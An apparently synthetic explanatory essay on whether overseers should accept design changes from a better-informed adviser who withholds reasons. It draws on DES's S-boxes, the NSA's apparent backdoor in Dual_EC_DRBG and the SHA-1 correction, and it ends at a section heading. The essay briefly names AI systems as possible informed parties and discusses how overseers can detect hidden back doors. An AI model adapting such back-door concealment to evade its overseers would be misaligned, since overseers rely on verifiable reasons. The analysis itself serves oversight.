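# Should overseers accept design changes from a more knowledgeable party who withholds its reasons?

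## The overseer's problem when reasons are withheld

Organisations responsible for a technical system often depend on advisers who understand it better than they do. Sometimes an adviser proposes a change but will not, or cannot, explain why. The organisation can inspect every detail of the change and still not know its purpose. Two episodes from cryptography, the practice of protecting information with secret keys, show how differently such cases can turn out.

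In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of encrypting data that IBM had designed with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). The government published the whole method, including eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, but not the rules the designers had used to fill the tables. Many people suspected a hidden weakness. Seventeen years later, Coppersmith (1994), one of the IBM designers, published the rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. They had made DES resistant to differential cryptanalysis, so the unexplained tables had protected users from a powerful attack that the IBM team knew by 1974 and that academic researchers published only around 1990.

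In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues encryption standards for the US government, approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator for making encryption keys. It relied on two fixed values that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without showing how it made them. Whoever chose those values could know a secret relation between them and use it to predict the generator's output. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had been deliberately weakening encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, conclude that the NSA had built a backdoor for itself into the generator. NIST withdrew it in 2014.

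The two standards looked much the same to a bank or software company deciding whether to rely on them. The same agency had advised the same standards body on both. Both standards contained numbers that anyone could see but whose origin was not explained, and outside cryptographers suspected foul play in both cases but could not prove it. The standards body was also poorly placed to judge for itself. Kostyuk and Landau report that it had no cryptographer on its staff when it called for proposals in 1973. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, found that three decades later it had nobody with expertise in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Dual_EC_DRBG. His assessment is one of several by outside experts in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology.

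### Overseer, informed party, unexplained change

The overseer, which economists call the principal, is the person or body that must accept or refuse a change and is responsible for the result. In both episodes the overseer was NIST, although every company free to choose whether to adopt the standard faced a smaller version of the same decision.

The informed party is the person, agency or AI system that proposes the change and knows more about it than the overseer. Here it was the NSA, together with IBM for DES.

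A change is unexplained when the overseer can see what it is, but the informed party withholds the reasons for it or cannot put them in terms the overseer can follow. This is different from a secret design. Any engineer could read the DES tables and build a working device from them, but no outsider could explain why the tables held those particular numbers.

The overseer's main fear is a back door (or "trapdoor"), a hidden property of a design that lets anyone who knows a secret defeat its protection. Felten distinguishes a "pure" trapdoor, which only its maker can ever exploit, from one that also lowers users' security against criminals and foreign intelligence services. He classed every suspected NSA trapdoor in NIST's standards as the second kind. An overseer who completely trusts the informed party's intentions would still have grounds to object, because others might exploit the back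 door.

### Ciphers, keys and random numbers

A cipher turns readable data into unreadable data and back again using a key, a string of bits that only the people communicating should know. An attacker who has the cipher but not the key can always try every possible key, which is called a brute-force search. DES has a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, and each further bit would double the number. That many keys was a serious obstacle in 1977. Smid (2021) recounts in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that by 1997 thousands of computers working together could find a DES key in 96 days, and that a purpose-built machine did it in 56 hours the following year.

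Cryptographers call a cipher strong if no attack does better than brute force. That claim covers all attacks, including unpublished ones, but an overseer can test a cipher only against the attacks it knows. Smid, who led the development of DES's successor at NIST, points out that promising designs often fall to attacks that were unknown when testing began. A more informed party may already know some unpublished attacks, as IBM and the NSA did in the 1970s.

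An S-box is a small table inside a cipher that replaces one group of bits with another. In DES, each S-box takes in six bits and puts out four. An S-box is in effect a block of constants, which are fixed numbers written into a standard. Whoever chooses an S-box or other constants has a lot of freedom, because a table chosen for its strength may look just as arbitrary as one chosen for a concealed weakness.

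Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so random number generators produce them. Physical sources of randomness are too slow to supply all the keys that modern networks need, so software stretches a short random string into a much longer one that should be indistinguishable from chance. Anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is, and users would not notice.

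A standard specifies a method exactly, so that products from different makers work together. It also concentrates the overseer's decision, because one body accepts a single set of constants that then goes into equipment all over the world. Most of that equipment is used by people who have never heard of the decision.

Cryptographers have long held that a cipher's method should be public and only its key secret, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. Users can replace a leaked key far more easily than a whole design, and a public design lets others look for flaws before an enemy finds them. Kostyuk and Landau note that cryptographers call algorithms closed to outside scrutiny "snake oil". NIST took the principle further in 1997, when it began an open competition to replace DES. Researchers tried to break fifteen candidates from ten countries and published their findings.

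The principle does not solve the problem of unexplained changes, though. DES met it, since the entire algorithm appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The constants of Dual_EC_DRBG were public too. Publishing a design lets outsiders try to break it but does not tell them what the designer was trying to achieve. If the designer knows an attack that they do not, they can study the design for years without understanding its purpose.

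### NIST and the NSA

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce and was called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) until 1988. It writes standards for federal computer systems, except national security systems. Its encryption standards bind only federal agencies, but banks, software makers and foreign governments have adopted many of them.

The NSA, part of the Department of Defense, had far more cryptographic expertise than NBS and was the obvious body to design a federal cipher in the early 1970s. Kostyuk and Landau explain that the NSA did not want its design techniques to become public, so NBS asked for outside proposals and the NSA evaluated them. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for the standards and required it to draw on the NSA's technical advice. Two years later the agencies set up a joint working group with three members from each. The NSA's members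 overrode NIST's in several disputes, and the public knew little about it.

The NSA is a difficult adviser because it has two jobs. In a public flyer, the NSA (2019) described them as "interconnected missions" to gather information that adversaries wish to keep secret and to protect American systems from theft or damage. A strong public standard helps the agency protect those systems, but a standard with a weakness that only the NSA knows about helps it gather information, because foreigners also use American standards. Felten writes that the agency has "an undeniable incentive" to influence standards so that it can defeat them.

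Both of the agency's missions shaped DES. Its advice helped strengthen the S-boxes, but an internal NSA history, which Kostyuk and Landau cite, confirms that the agency also pressured IBM into a 56-bit key when IBM had wanted 64 bits. The shorter key made a brute-force search 256 times easier.

A commenter on the technology news site LWN, farnz (2025), doubts in *Bernstein's Blog* that it would help to attribute this contradiction to rival departments and find out which one is speaking. farnz argues that a single person with both tasks would face the same contradiction, and outsiders would still have to guess which task took priority on a given day. This is only a reader's opinion, but the logic is sound. NIST (2016), in the rules it wrote for itself after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, acknowledges a possible "tension" between its mission and those of the security agencies. It still consults the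 NSA, as the law requires, and technical staff from the two agencies meet every month.

### Hidden, unintelligible and false reasons

"Unexplained" changes cover at least three situations that call for different responses, though people tend to speak of them as if they were alike.

The informed party may have a reason and hide it, as happened with the S-boxes. According to Coppersmith, the decision to keep the design rules secret followed discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers, and would have narrowed the United States' lead over other countries. A reason of this kind exists in words, so somebody with the right clearance could read and judge it.

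In other cases the informed party cannot give a reason that the overseer would understand. Sometimes this is because the overseer lacks the expertise. Felten found that NIST staff in the mid-2000s deferred to the NSA on Dual_EC_DRBG and spent their time on parts of the standard closer to their own expertise, so a full explanation in terms of elliptic curves would have been of limited use to them. Hiring a specialist can solve that problem, and NIST has since done so. But when a computer program searches through millions of designs and returns the one with the best score, there may be no reason that anyone could state. Demanding candour would not help the overseer then, because nobody is withholding anything.

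The informed party may also give a reason that is not the real one. This is the hardest situation to notice because nothing appears to be missing. The NSA told NIST that it wanted Dual_EC_DRBG in the standard so that devices already running the generator could qualify for federal certification. It also said it had generated the constants in a secure, classified way. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of the experts who reported to NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, accepted that the statement about the constants "may be literally true". Kostyuk and Landau speak of "half-truths", which can mislead as much as false statements if the overseer takes them for the whole explanation.

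How far the NSA set out to deceive is still partly a matter of inference. Lipner saw no clear signs of a deliberate attempt to undermine the algorithm in the history that NIST presented. Felten, who heard the same briefings, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor. These two experienced reviewers disagreed even with hindsight and the leaked documents, so NIST's staff had little chance of settling the matter by judging how sincere their colleagues seemed.

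### Why honest and dishonest parties give the same answer

An honest party that knows of an unpublished attack has good grounds for withholding its reasons, because explaining the defence would reveal the attack and make every system without the defence a target. It therefore says that it cannot explain without helping adversaries. A dishonest party protecting a back door will say the same thing, and can do so just as easily.

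A little arithmetic shows what the overseer can learn from this. Let *h* be the chance that an honest party in this position would keep silent, and *d* the chance that a dishonest one would. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

odds of good faith after the silence = odds before × (*h* / *d*).

If both kinds of party are equally likely to keep silent, the ratio is 1 and the overseer learns nothing from the silence. Suppose instead that the overseer starts at 4 to 1 in favour of good faith, and that honest parties keep silent half as often as dishonest ones. The odds then drop to 2 to 1, which lowers the probability of good faith from 80% to about 67%. That is a reason for more care, but not proof of bad faith.

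The overseer's conclusion then depends on whether an honest party would have needed the secrecy. For the constants of Dual_EC_DRBG, the overseer can answer this fairly well. Lipner observed that other ways of generating them were just as secure and could have been public, so the secrecy had "no clear justification". An honest agency could easily have been more open, which makes *h* small. For the S-boxes, an outsider in 1977 could not have made the estimate, because the honest reason for silence was the existence of differential cryptanalysis, which the outsider had never heard of.

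An overseer who learns a secret reason may have to withhold it from others in turn. While planning the competition to replace DES, NIST's staff asked what they would do if the NSA reported a classified weakness in one of the candidates. NIST would have had to mark down the design without telling its designers why, and then defend that decision. NIST discussed the problem with the NSA and, Smid writes, "no good solution was found". NIST went ahead, hoping the situation would not arise, and it did not. NIST has since promised to make every effort to publish "a meaningful summary" whenever restricted information materially affects a standard. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because some summaries would reveal the secret.

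### The overseer's options

A member of NIST's staff told the outside experts that the agency had asked itself the wrong question about Dual_EC_DRBG. It had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" It should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. The overseer can answer the better question by studying the design, without having to read anyone's mind. It also leaves room for more responses than belief or disbelief. An overseer can:

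- Accept the change as it stands, on the strength of the informed party's word or record. Whether this is the better bet depends on an acceptance threshold, the probability of good faith above which accepting does more good than harm.
- Refuse it, and keep the old design or look for another.
- Ask for a check that reveals no reasons. With verifiable generation, the informed party chooses constants by a published procedure that leaves almost no freedom to hide anything. In a cleared review, outsiders see the secret material but may publish only their verdict. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, and a machine-checked proof is one whose every step a small trusted program can verify.
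- Accept it in a form that limits the damage if the informed party turns out to be dishonest or mistaken. Hybrid encryption, for example, combines two different methods so that an attacker must break both. A standard can let users substitute constants of their own, or an overseer can approve a design for a fixed term and then look at it again, as NIST did with DES about every five years.

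## The S-boxes of the Data Encryption Standard

In May 1973 NBS (now NIST) published a call for encryption algorithms that could protect government computer data. It received replies but nothing it could use, because very few people outside the NSA knew how to design a cipher. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) reprints a briefing paper in which NBS said there were fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA. NBS therefore asked the NSA to evaluate any submissions, and to provide an algorithm of its own if none arrived.

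IBM submitted a candidate in response to a second call in August 1974. The company had been studying encryption since the late 1960s, and its researcher Horst Feistel had invented a cipher called Lucifer. IBM needed a cipher for the cash machines it was building for Lloyds Bank in London. A team under Walter Tuchman reworked Lucifer into the algorithm that became DES.

NBS published the whole algorithm in March 1975 and asked for comments that August. In October it heard from Martin Hellman of Stanford University. He and his colleague Whitfield Diffie, who became the standard's best-known critics, thought the key was too short. Critics also suspected a trap door in the S-boxes.

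NBS held two workshops in 1976, one on the cost of a machine for searching keys and one on the mathematics of the cipher. Smid and Branstad, who both worked at NBS, write in *The Data Encryption Standard* (1988) that the decision to issue the standard without changes came immediately afterwards. Nobody had found a trap door. Users and manufacturers thought the key would be long enough for 10 to 15 years, and some feared that the government would not let them export equipment with a longer one. NBS published the standard on 15 January 1977.

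### What an S-box does

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, split into two halves, in sixteen rounds. In each round, it mixes one half with 48 bits of the key, passes the mixture through the eight S-boxes, and uses the result to scramble the other half. The halves then swap places.

The mixing uses exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. XOR is simple to undo, and the other steps in a round, apart from the S-boxes, only copy or move bits. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that is not linear. Without them, every output bit would be the XOR of some message bits and key bits, and an attacker could find the key by solving a set of simple equations.

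Each S-box is a table with four rows and sixteen columns. The first and last of the six input bits select the row, and the middle four select the column. In the first S-box, for example, the input 000100 selects the first row and third column. The entry there is 13, so the output is 1101, which is 13 in binary.

Loebenberger and Nüsken calculate that the designers could choose from 2^256 possible tables of this size, a number comparable to the number of particles in the observable universe. The whole cipher had to fit on a single chip, and Coppersmith recalls that 1974 technology limited each S-box to six input bits and four output bits.

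### What the critics could see in 1976

The workshop on the mathematics brought together 42 people from government, industry and universities on 21 and 22 September 1976. Neil Sloane of Bell Labs remarked that the S-boxes looked constructed instead of random. Tuchman agreed that they were. He said IBM had selected tables that made the cipher stronger, then chosen the ones among them that needed the simplest circuits. He would not say what made a table strong. When IBM applied for permission to export the algorithm, it had learned that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", and the NSA had asked it to keep those principles secret.

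This did not satisfy John Scantlin of Lexar, a company that wanted to use DES for large transfers of money. He said that Lexar knew "how the algorithm works, but not why it works", and that its own analysis was making it more uneasy. Lexar had found a good deal of structure in the S-boxes. The fourth, for example, was 75% redundant, so much of it can be worked out from the rest. Lexar also pointed out that flipping every bit of both the message and the key flips every bit of the output, which lets an attacker with the right pairs of messages halve the work of a brute-force search. Hellman and six colleagues worked backwards from the tables to several of IBM's design rules, as Coppersmith later acknowledged.

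Nobody could use any of this to attack the cipher. One participant had studied the structure and found no weakness, but thought it might resemble structures that could hide a trap door.

The NSA answered Lexar's paper point by point in June 1977, five months after NBS had issued the standard. The agency identified which patterns were deliberate but did not give the reasons for them. For example, Lexar had noticed that changing one input bit of an S-box always changes at least two output bits, and the NSA confirmed that this was a design criterion. It described many of the other patterns as "interesting structure" in which nobody had discovered a weakness, and suggested that some came from the chip's layout or quirks in a computer program.

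The structure the critics found could not settle the question, because the tables would show structure whether they were built to resist a secret attack or to permit one. The critics' failure to find an attack was slightly better evidence of good faith, but they could only try methods they knew. An NBS official told them that if there was something wrong with the S-boxes they should say so, which put the burden of proof on the critics, who were least able to meet it. IBM had spent seventeen person-years trying to break the cipher and said it had found no shortcut. Its account of those attempts would have helped, but the NSA had asked IBM not to release that either.

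Several participants suggested ways around the problem. The historian David Kahn asked why nobody picked the S-boxes out of a hat, and Sloane recommended random tables. Another proposal was to combine three sets of tables, one each from NBS, the designers and the engineers' professional society IEEE, so that no single party controlled the result. Robert Morris of Bell Labs was shocked by the secrecy but disagreed with Sloane, because he thought well-designed tables must be significantly better than random ones.

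By the end, most of the participants accepted Tuchman's assurance that the structure made the cipher stronger. Hellman was willing to agree that DES was probably the best standard available at the time, but he still wanted the classified material released.

### The reason for the secrecy

In its written reply to the workshop, NBS said that design criteria for government cryptographic systems are always classified. Some of IBM's criteria overlapped with classified ones, so neither the government nor IBM would publish them. NBS thus told the critics which rule applied without explaining what harm publication would do. Publication would have exposed differential cryptanalysis, and NBS could not have explained this without revealing the technique.

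Some participants argued that principles IBM had discovered by itself should be publishable. They had a point, because others could presumably make the same discovery, though doing so took them a long time. Coppersmith traces some of the ideas to Bert den Boer's 1988 attack on a Japanese cipher, FEAL. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES at a conference in 1989 without explaining how it worked, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a later version of FEAL. Several papers by Shamir and Eli Biham soon followed.

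IBM's designers spoke up only because outsiders had found the attack for themselves. Biham and Shamir (1993) report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith told them, shortly before their book went to press, that his team had known of the attack since 1974. When they asked whether it was the strongest attack on DES that the team had known, he refused to say. IBM published the full design rules in 1994. The reasons for tables designed around 1974 therefore took 16 years to emerge if one counts to the rediscovery, or 20 if one counts to IBM's paper. In 1977 no overseer could have known how long the wait would be, or whether it would end.

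### How the tables resist differential cryptanalysis

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the target's equipment encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and then studies how the difference changes from round to round. The key is XORed with the data before it reaches each S-box, so the attacker does not know what goes in. But the same key bits are applied to both messages. If *a* and *b* are the two pieces of data and *k* is the piece of key, then

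(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key cancels out. The attacker cannot tell what the two inputs are but does know the difference between them.

The next step is to predict the difference between the two outputs. An S-box has 64 possible inputs, which form 32 pairs for any given difference. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would occur for two pairs, but some are more common than others. Coppersmith gives the example of the input difference 110100 in the first S-box, for which only eight of the 16 output differences occur. One of them, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. For example, the S-box turns the inputs 000100 and 110000, which differ by 110100, into 1101 and 1111, which differ by 0010.

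An attacker who sends this difference into the first S-box can therefore predict the output difference correctly a quarter of the time without knowing the key. The attacker can link such predictions into one for the whole cipher. That prediction will nearly always fail, but when an encrypted pair has the predicted difference, the attacker can assume that every prediction in the chain held and work out some of the key bits from the pair.

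IBM's rules made these chains improbable. Under one rule, no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so the example above is at the limit. Each S-box that a difference passes through therefore multiplies the chain's probability by a quarter or less. Other rules made differences spread. A change in one input bit had to alter at least two output bits, the property Lexar had noticed, and the wiring between rounds carried those bits to different S-boxes.

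One kind of chain remained attractive to an attacker. It passes through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and through none in the rounds between. IBM wrote a separate rule for this case and arranged the S-boxes to make the best chain of this kind as unlikely as it could. The probability of getting through two rounds is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234.

Biham and Shamir found a way to avoid predicting all sixteen rounds, but the chain still has to hold for twelve. This requires six successes in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 2^47.

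Their attack on the full cipher therefore needs about 2^47 (roughly 140 trillion) chosen messages. It was the first published attack to beat brute force on the full DES, but nobody could have used it in practice. The attacker would have to get the target's machine to encrypt more than 10^15 bytes of chosen text under the secret key, whereas a brute-force search runs on the attacker's equipment.

The best evidence that the S-boxes protected the cipher comes from changing them. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, quotes Biham and Shamir's results. Putting the same eight S-boxes in a certain different order makes the cipher breakable in about 2^38 steps. With random S-boxes it is "very easy to break". Changing even one entry in one S-box can weaken it. Any cryptographer can repeat the calculations, so these results do not depend on anybody's memory or honesty.

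Designers who did not know the attack produced much weaker ciphers. Generalized DES, a variant from the 1980s, was meant to run faster with no loss of security. Schneier reports that Biham and Shamir could break a sixteen-round version of it with six chosen messages.

Morris had been right at the workshop by a wide margin. Choosing the S-boxes at random would have ended the suspicion of a trap door, but it would also have left DES open to an attack that IBM already knew. The same objection applies to verifiable generation whenever most of the possible constants are bad. A procedure that keeps the chooser from hiding a weakness may also keep the chooser from avoiding one, unless the published procedure includes the tests that the constants must pass. For DES, the NSA wanted to keep those tests secret.

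The protection also had limits. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which exploits places where an S-box is almost linear. The attacker looks for a group of input bits and a group of output bits whose XORs agree noticeably more or less than half the time. One of IBM's rules restricted this for individual output bits, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the criteria did not include a stronger rule covering combinations of them. Matsui's attack needs about a tenth as much text as the differential one, and it works with any text the attacker knows. Coppersmith still considered it much harder than a brute-force search.

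Perhaps neither IBM nor the NSA knew of linear cryptanalysis in 1974, or perhaps the NSA knew and did not tell IBM. The tables are consistent with both possibilities, so they cannot show how much the agency knew. Either way, users were protected only against attacks that the designers knew about and chose to block.

### Who changed the S-boxes?

People who were involved have given conflicting accounts of whether the NSA changed IBM's S-boxes. In a popular version of the story, IBM sent them to the agency, which quietly replaced them with better ones.

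The first official answer came from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, whose *Unclassified Summary* (1978) presents the conclusions of a classified staff study. The study drew on interviews with the NSA, NBS, IBM and others and on more than 200 pages of documents. It found that the NSA "indirectly assisted in the development of the S box structures" but "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way", and that IBM had made all the relevant decisions.

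This was an early form of cleared review, and its finding that there was no trap door has held up. But it could have been more informative. The summary does not explain what indirect assistance meant. It reports the NSA's own certification that the algorithm had no known mathematical weakness, but mentions no independent test of the S-boxes. Most academic critics kept their view, having been given little reason to change it.

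The internal NSA history that Kostyuk and Landau cite, now declassified, describes a closer relationship. According to that history, the NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work jointly on the cipher, and the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes.

Dickie George, an NSA official, went further in a 2011 talk reported in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). He had served on one of the agency's evaluation teams in the 1970s and had spent a year assembling the story from old documents. "We had to change the S-boxes," he said, so that they would withstand practical attacks. He also said that he had never heard of some of the evaluation teams, and that their notes did not all agree.

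IBM's own people disagreed about the NSA's role. Tuchman insisted that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire". Alan Konheim, a mathematician on the team, recalled that IBM had sent the S-boxes to Washington and got back completely different ones. His later essay, *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*, mentions a rumour that the NSA had suggested a back door, and says that two outside consultants hired by IBM found no evidence of one. Coppersmith, who helped to design the S-boxes, credits the NSA with technical advice and describes the defence against differential cryptanalysis as IBM's work.

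Some of these statements conflict less than they appear to. Tuchman told the 1976 workshop that the published algorithm was exactly what IBM had submitted, which does not rule out changes before the submission. "Change" could also mean either that the NSA wrote new tables or that it told IBM the old ones failed some test and left IBM to produce replacements. In its reply to Lexar, the agency described the S-boxes as "randomly chosen, then tested to meet design criteria". Schneier repeats a remark by Tuchman that IBM ran computer programs for months to produce them. If the S-boxes were made this way, nobody chose the individual numbers, and the main question is who supplied the tests.

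It is well established that IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed the S-boxes to resist it. The NSA is also known to have examined and influenced the S-boxes, and to have asked IBM to keep the design criteria secret. No one has established whether the NSA rewrote the S-boxes itself, or whether IBM's version would have been weak without the agency's help. Comparing IBM's first S-boxes with the final ones would answer both questions.

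The answer affects how much credit the NSA deserves. If it found a weakness that IBM had missed and had it repaired, then it used secret knowledge to protect the public, even though doing so somewhat reduced its own ability to read messages. If IBM had already solved the problem, the agency mainly asked IBM to keep quiet about its own good work. People who cite DES as a reason to trust the NSA usually assume the first version, and the evidence for that version is mostly the recollection of one of the agency's own officials and a remark by Konheim.

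### The shorter key

There is less doubt that the NSA pressed for a shorter key. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. According to the NSA's internal history, it had asked for 48 bits, and 56 was a compromise with IBM's 64. In an email that Konheim cites, Tuchman later attributed the limit to the chip's design. The design may have played some part, but the NSA had little reason to claim falsely, in a secret history, that it had pressed for weaker encryption.

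The mathematicians at the 1976 workshop reached a consensus that a 56-bit key was acceptable, that 64 bits would have been better and that 48 would have been unacceptable.

Diffie and Hellman calculated that a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second, could search all the 56-bit keys in about a day. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, and expected the price of computing to fall tenfold every five years. Participants in the first NBS workshop thought such a machine would cost at least $72 million and would not be ready until 1990. Tuchman guessed that it would cost nearer $200 million and did not believe anyone would ever build one.

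In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, presented the first public machine, which needed 56 hours to find a key and cost less than $250,000 to build. Hellman's forecast implied a price of about $200,000 by 1987, so he was roughly right about the cost but a decade too early. The officials and engineers who dismissed him were more wrong than he was. A government agency could have secretly built a machine much sooner.

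Hellman could make this argument without secret information because the key length was public and the rest took only arithmetic and a guess about the price of chips. He had no comparable information about the S-boxes, so the critics could not assess that part of the NSA's advice. They correctly warned that the advice on key length harmed users, but their suspicions about the S-box changes, which protected users, were mistaken.

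The two pieces of advice may have served a single policy. According to the internal history, the NSA worked to strengthen DES against every attack except brute force. That would suit an agency that wanted to protect American data and also read other people's, since only an organisation with a very large budget could search the keys. Hellman suspected as much in his letter of October 1975, writing that DES was probably safe against commercial attackers but might be "extremely vulnerable to attack by an intelligence organization".

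George gave a more innocent explanation. He said that the NSA had wanted the algorithm to be as strong as possible, and that its evaluators had not expected DES to last as long as it did. Some evidence supports this. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, and most of the scientists it consulted expected the cipher to be secure for at least five to ten years. But the NSA asked for a 48-bit key when the designer was offering 64 bits, which an agency that wanted the strongest possible algorithm would not have done.

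Users could make up for the short key without anyone's permission. Participants in the 1976 workshop had already suggested running the algorithm two or three times in succession. Triple DES, which many banks later adopted, did this with more than one key. A brute-force search then took about 2^112 attempts, but encryption was slower.

Some designers also tried to improve the S-boxes by changing their order or replacing their contents. Schneier warns against doing this blindly, because it could remove the defence against differential cryptanalysis. Trusting the NSA on everything meant accepting a key that was too short, but designers who replaced the S-boxes out of blanket distrust could easily end up with a weaker cipher than the original.

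## The revised Secure Hash Algorithm and the Skipjack cipher

The public waited almost twenty years for IBM to explain the S-boxes. In the 1990s, outsiders judged two other NSA designs sooner, and without any public explanation. One was a small correction to a hash function, which NIST published, so anyone could study it. The other was Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA kept secret. Five experts with security clearances examined it on the public's behalf.

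### What a hash function is for

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The NSA designed the Secure Hash Algorithm, which produces 160-bit digests, and NIST issued it as a standard in May 1993. Its main use is in digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Signing a long message is slow, so the sender signs the digest instead.

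Signing a message's digest is safe only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two messages with the same digest. A fraudster who had a fair contract and a ruinous one with the same digest could ask a customer to sign the fair one, and the signature would also be valid on the ruinous one.

Collisions must exist, because there are far more possible messages than digests. A good hash function makes them impractical to find. An attacker who tries messages at random needs about 2^80 of them to find a collision between 160-bit digests. The number is much smaller than 2^160 because each new message can match any of the earlier ones, just as two people in a group of 23 will probably share a birthday. Cryptographers consider a hash function broken if someone can find collisions with less work than this "birthday attack".

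### One added operation

In April 1994 NIST announced that it would correct a "minor flaw" in the algorithm. NSA researchers had found the flaw while continuing to evaluate their own design. NIST did not describe the flaw. It told users that the algorithm was less secure than the NSA had first thought but still extremely reliable, and that they could keep using it until the correction took effect.

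Three months later NIST printed the exact change in the Federal Register and asked for comments. The algorithm takes in a message sixteen 32-bit words at a time and expands them to eighty words before mixing them together. In the 1993 version, each new word was the XOR of four earlier ones:

W(t) = W(t−3) ⊕ W(t−8) ⊕ W(t−14) ⊕ W(t−16)

The revised version then rotates the result one place to the left, so the leftmost bit moves to the right-hand end. Nothing else in the algorithm changed. Cryptographers now call the original SHA-0 and the revision SHA-1.

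The new standard, NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (1995), gives only one reason for the rotation, that it "improves the security". The Secretary of Commerce received a detailed justification before approving the standard, and NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (1995) invited the public to inspect that document at a government reading room in Washington. Cryptographers cannot have learned much from it, since specialists were still writing in 1998 that nobody had justified the change.

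An overseer in 1994 had fairly good grounds for accepting the correction anyway. Refusing it would have meant keeping the same agency's older design, which the agency now called faulty. The change also left little room to hide anything. A 32-bit word can rotate by only 31 different distances, whereas the designers of DES had 2^256 possible tables for each S-box. NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) also reported that the Defense Department had approved the standard for signing some classified data. The department would hardly have done so if it knew of a weakness that a foreign intelligence service might find, although a trapdoor that only the NSA could use might not have deterred it.

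### How outsiders confirmed the correction

In 1998 Chabaud and Joux, two cryptographers at a French defence research centre, worked out what the rotation was for. Their paper, *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, describes an attack related to differential cryptanalysis. The attacker flips one bit in one of the eighty words, then flips bits in the next five words to cancel the effect. This cancellation works only some of the time, so the attacker wants to rely on it as few times as possible. The attacker can choose only the first sixteen words, and the expansion determines the other sixty-four, so the flipped bits have to follow a pattern that the expansion would produce.

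In SHA-0 such patterns are easy to find. The expansion uses only XOR, which never moves a bit to a different position, so it splits into 32 identical smaller expansions that each turn 16 bits into 80. A smaller expansion has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Chabaud and Joux found 128 inputs that met their basic conditions. The best attack they built from these needed about 2^61 operations, roughly 500,000 times fewer than the birthday attack.

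The rotation ties the 32 small expansions together, so an attacker can no longer search one on its own. Chabaud and Joux found SHA-0 patterns with as few as 27 disturbances, but calculated that SHA-1 almost certainly had no suitable pattern with fewer than 100. Each disturbance divides the attack's chance of success by at least four, so their method was useless against SHA-1. They called this "strong evidence" that the revision had raised security, and thought the new expansion looked designed to stop this kind of attack.

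The NSA had been at least four years ahead of open research. Because its correction changed only the message expansion, it also showed outsiders where to look for the flaw. A party that repairs a public design reveals something about its reason, even if it explains nothing.

Joux and three colleagues announced the first actual collision in SHA-0 in August 2004. Financial Cryptography's *SHA0 is cracked* (2004) reprints their two messages, which anyone with a computer could check. The search took about 80,000 hours of processor time on a supercomputer, or about 2^51 operations. Within a week, Xiaoyun Wang's team presented a method that an attendee at that year's Crypto conference estimated would take about 2^40. Other researchers could find collisions only in reduced versions of SHA-1, such as one with 34 rounds instead of 80, and NIST assured users that nobody had broken the full function.

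| Year | Cost of a collision in SHA-0 | Cost of a collision in SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday attack | 2^80 | 2^80 |
| 1998 | 2^61 | 2^80 |
| 2004 | 2^51 (collision found), then about 2^40 | 2^80 |
| 2005 | 2^39 | 2^69 |
| 2017 | | about 2^63 (collision found) |

In February 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack on the full SHA-1 function. McCanna recounts in *History of discoveries of weakness in SHA-1* that in 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same digest. The rotation therefore postponed the first collision by 13 years.

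NIST wrote in 1994 that the correction would restore the algorithm's original level of security, but by 2005 it clearly had not fully done so. As with DES and linear cryptanalysis, nobody can tell from the design whether the NSA knew of the later attacks.

SHA-1 is still in limited use in 2026. NIST has told federal agencies to stop creating digital signatures with it, but lets them use it to verify old signatures, derive keys and generate random numbers. In January, Goldman (2026) asked in *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1* whether SHA-1 was still approved, and a respondent confirmed that it was for uses where collisions do not matter. NIST plans to remove it from the hash standard and its last remaining protocols by the end of 2030.

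### A cipher nobody could see

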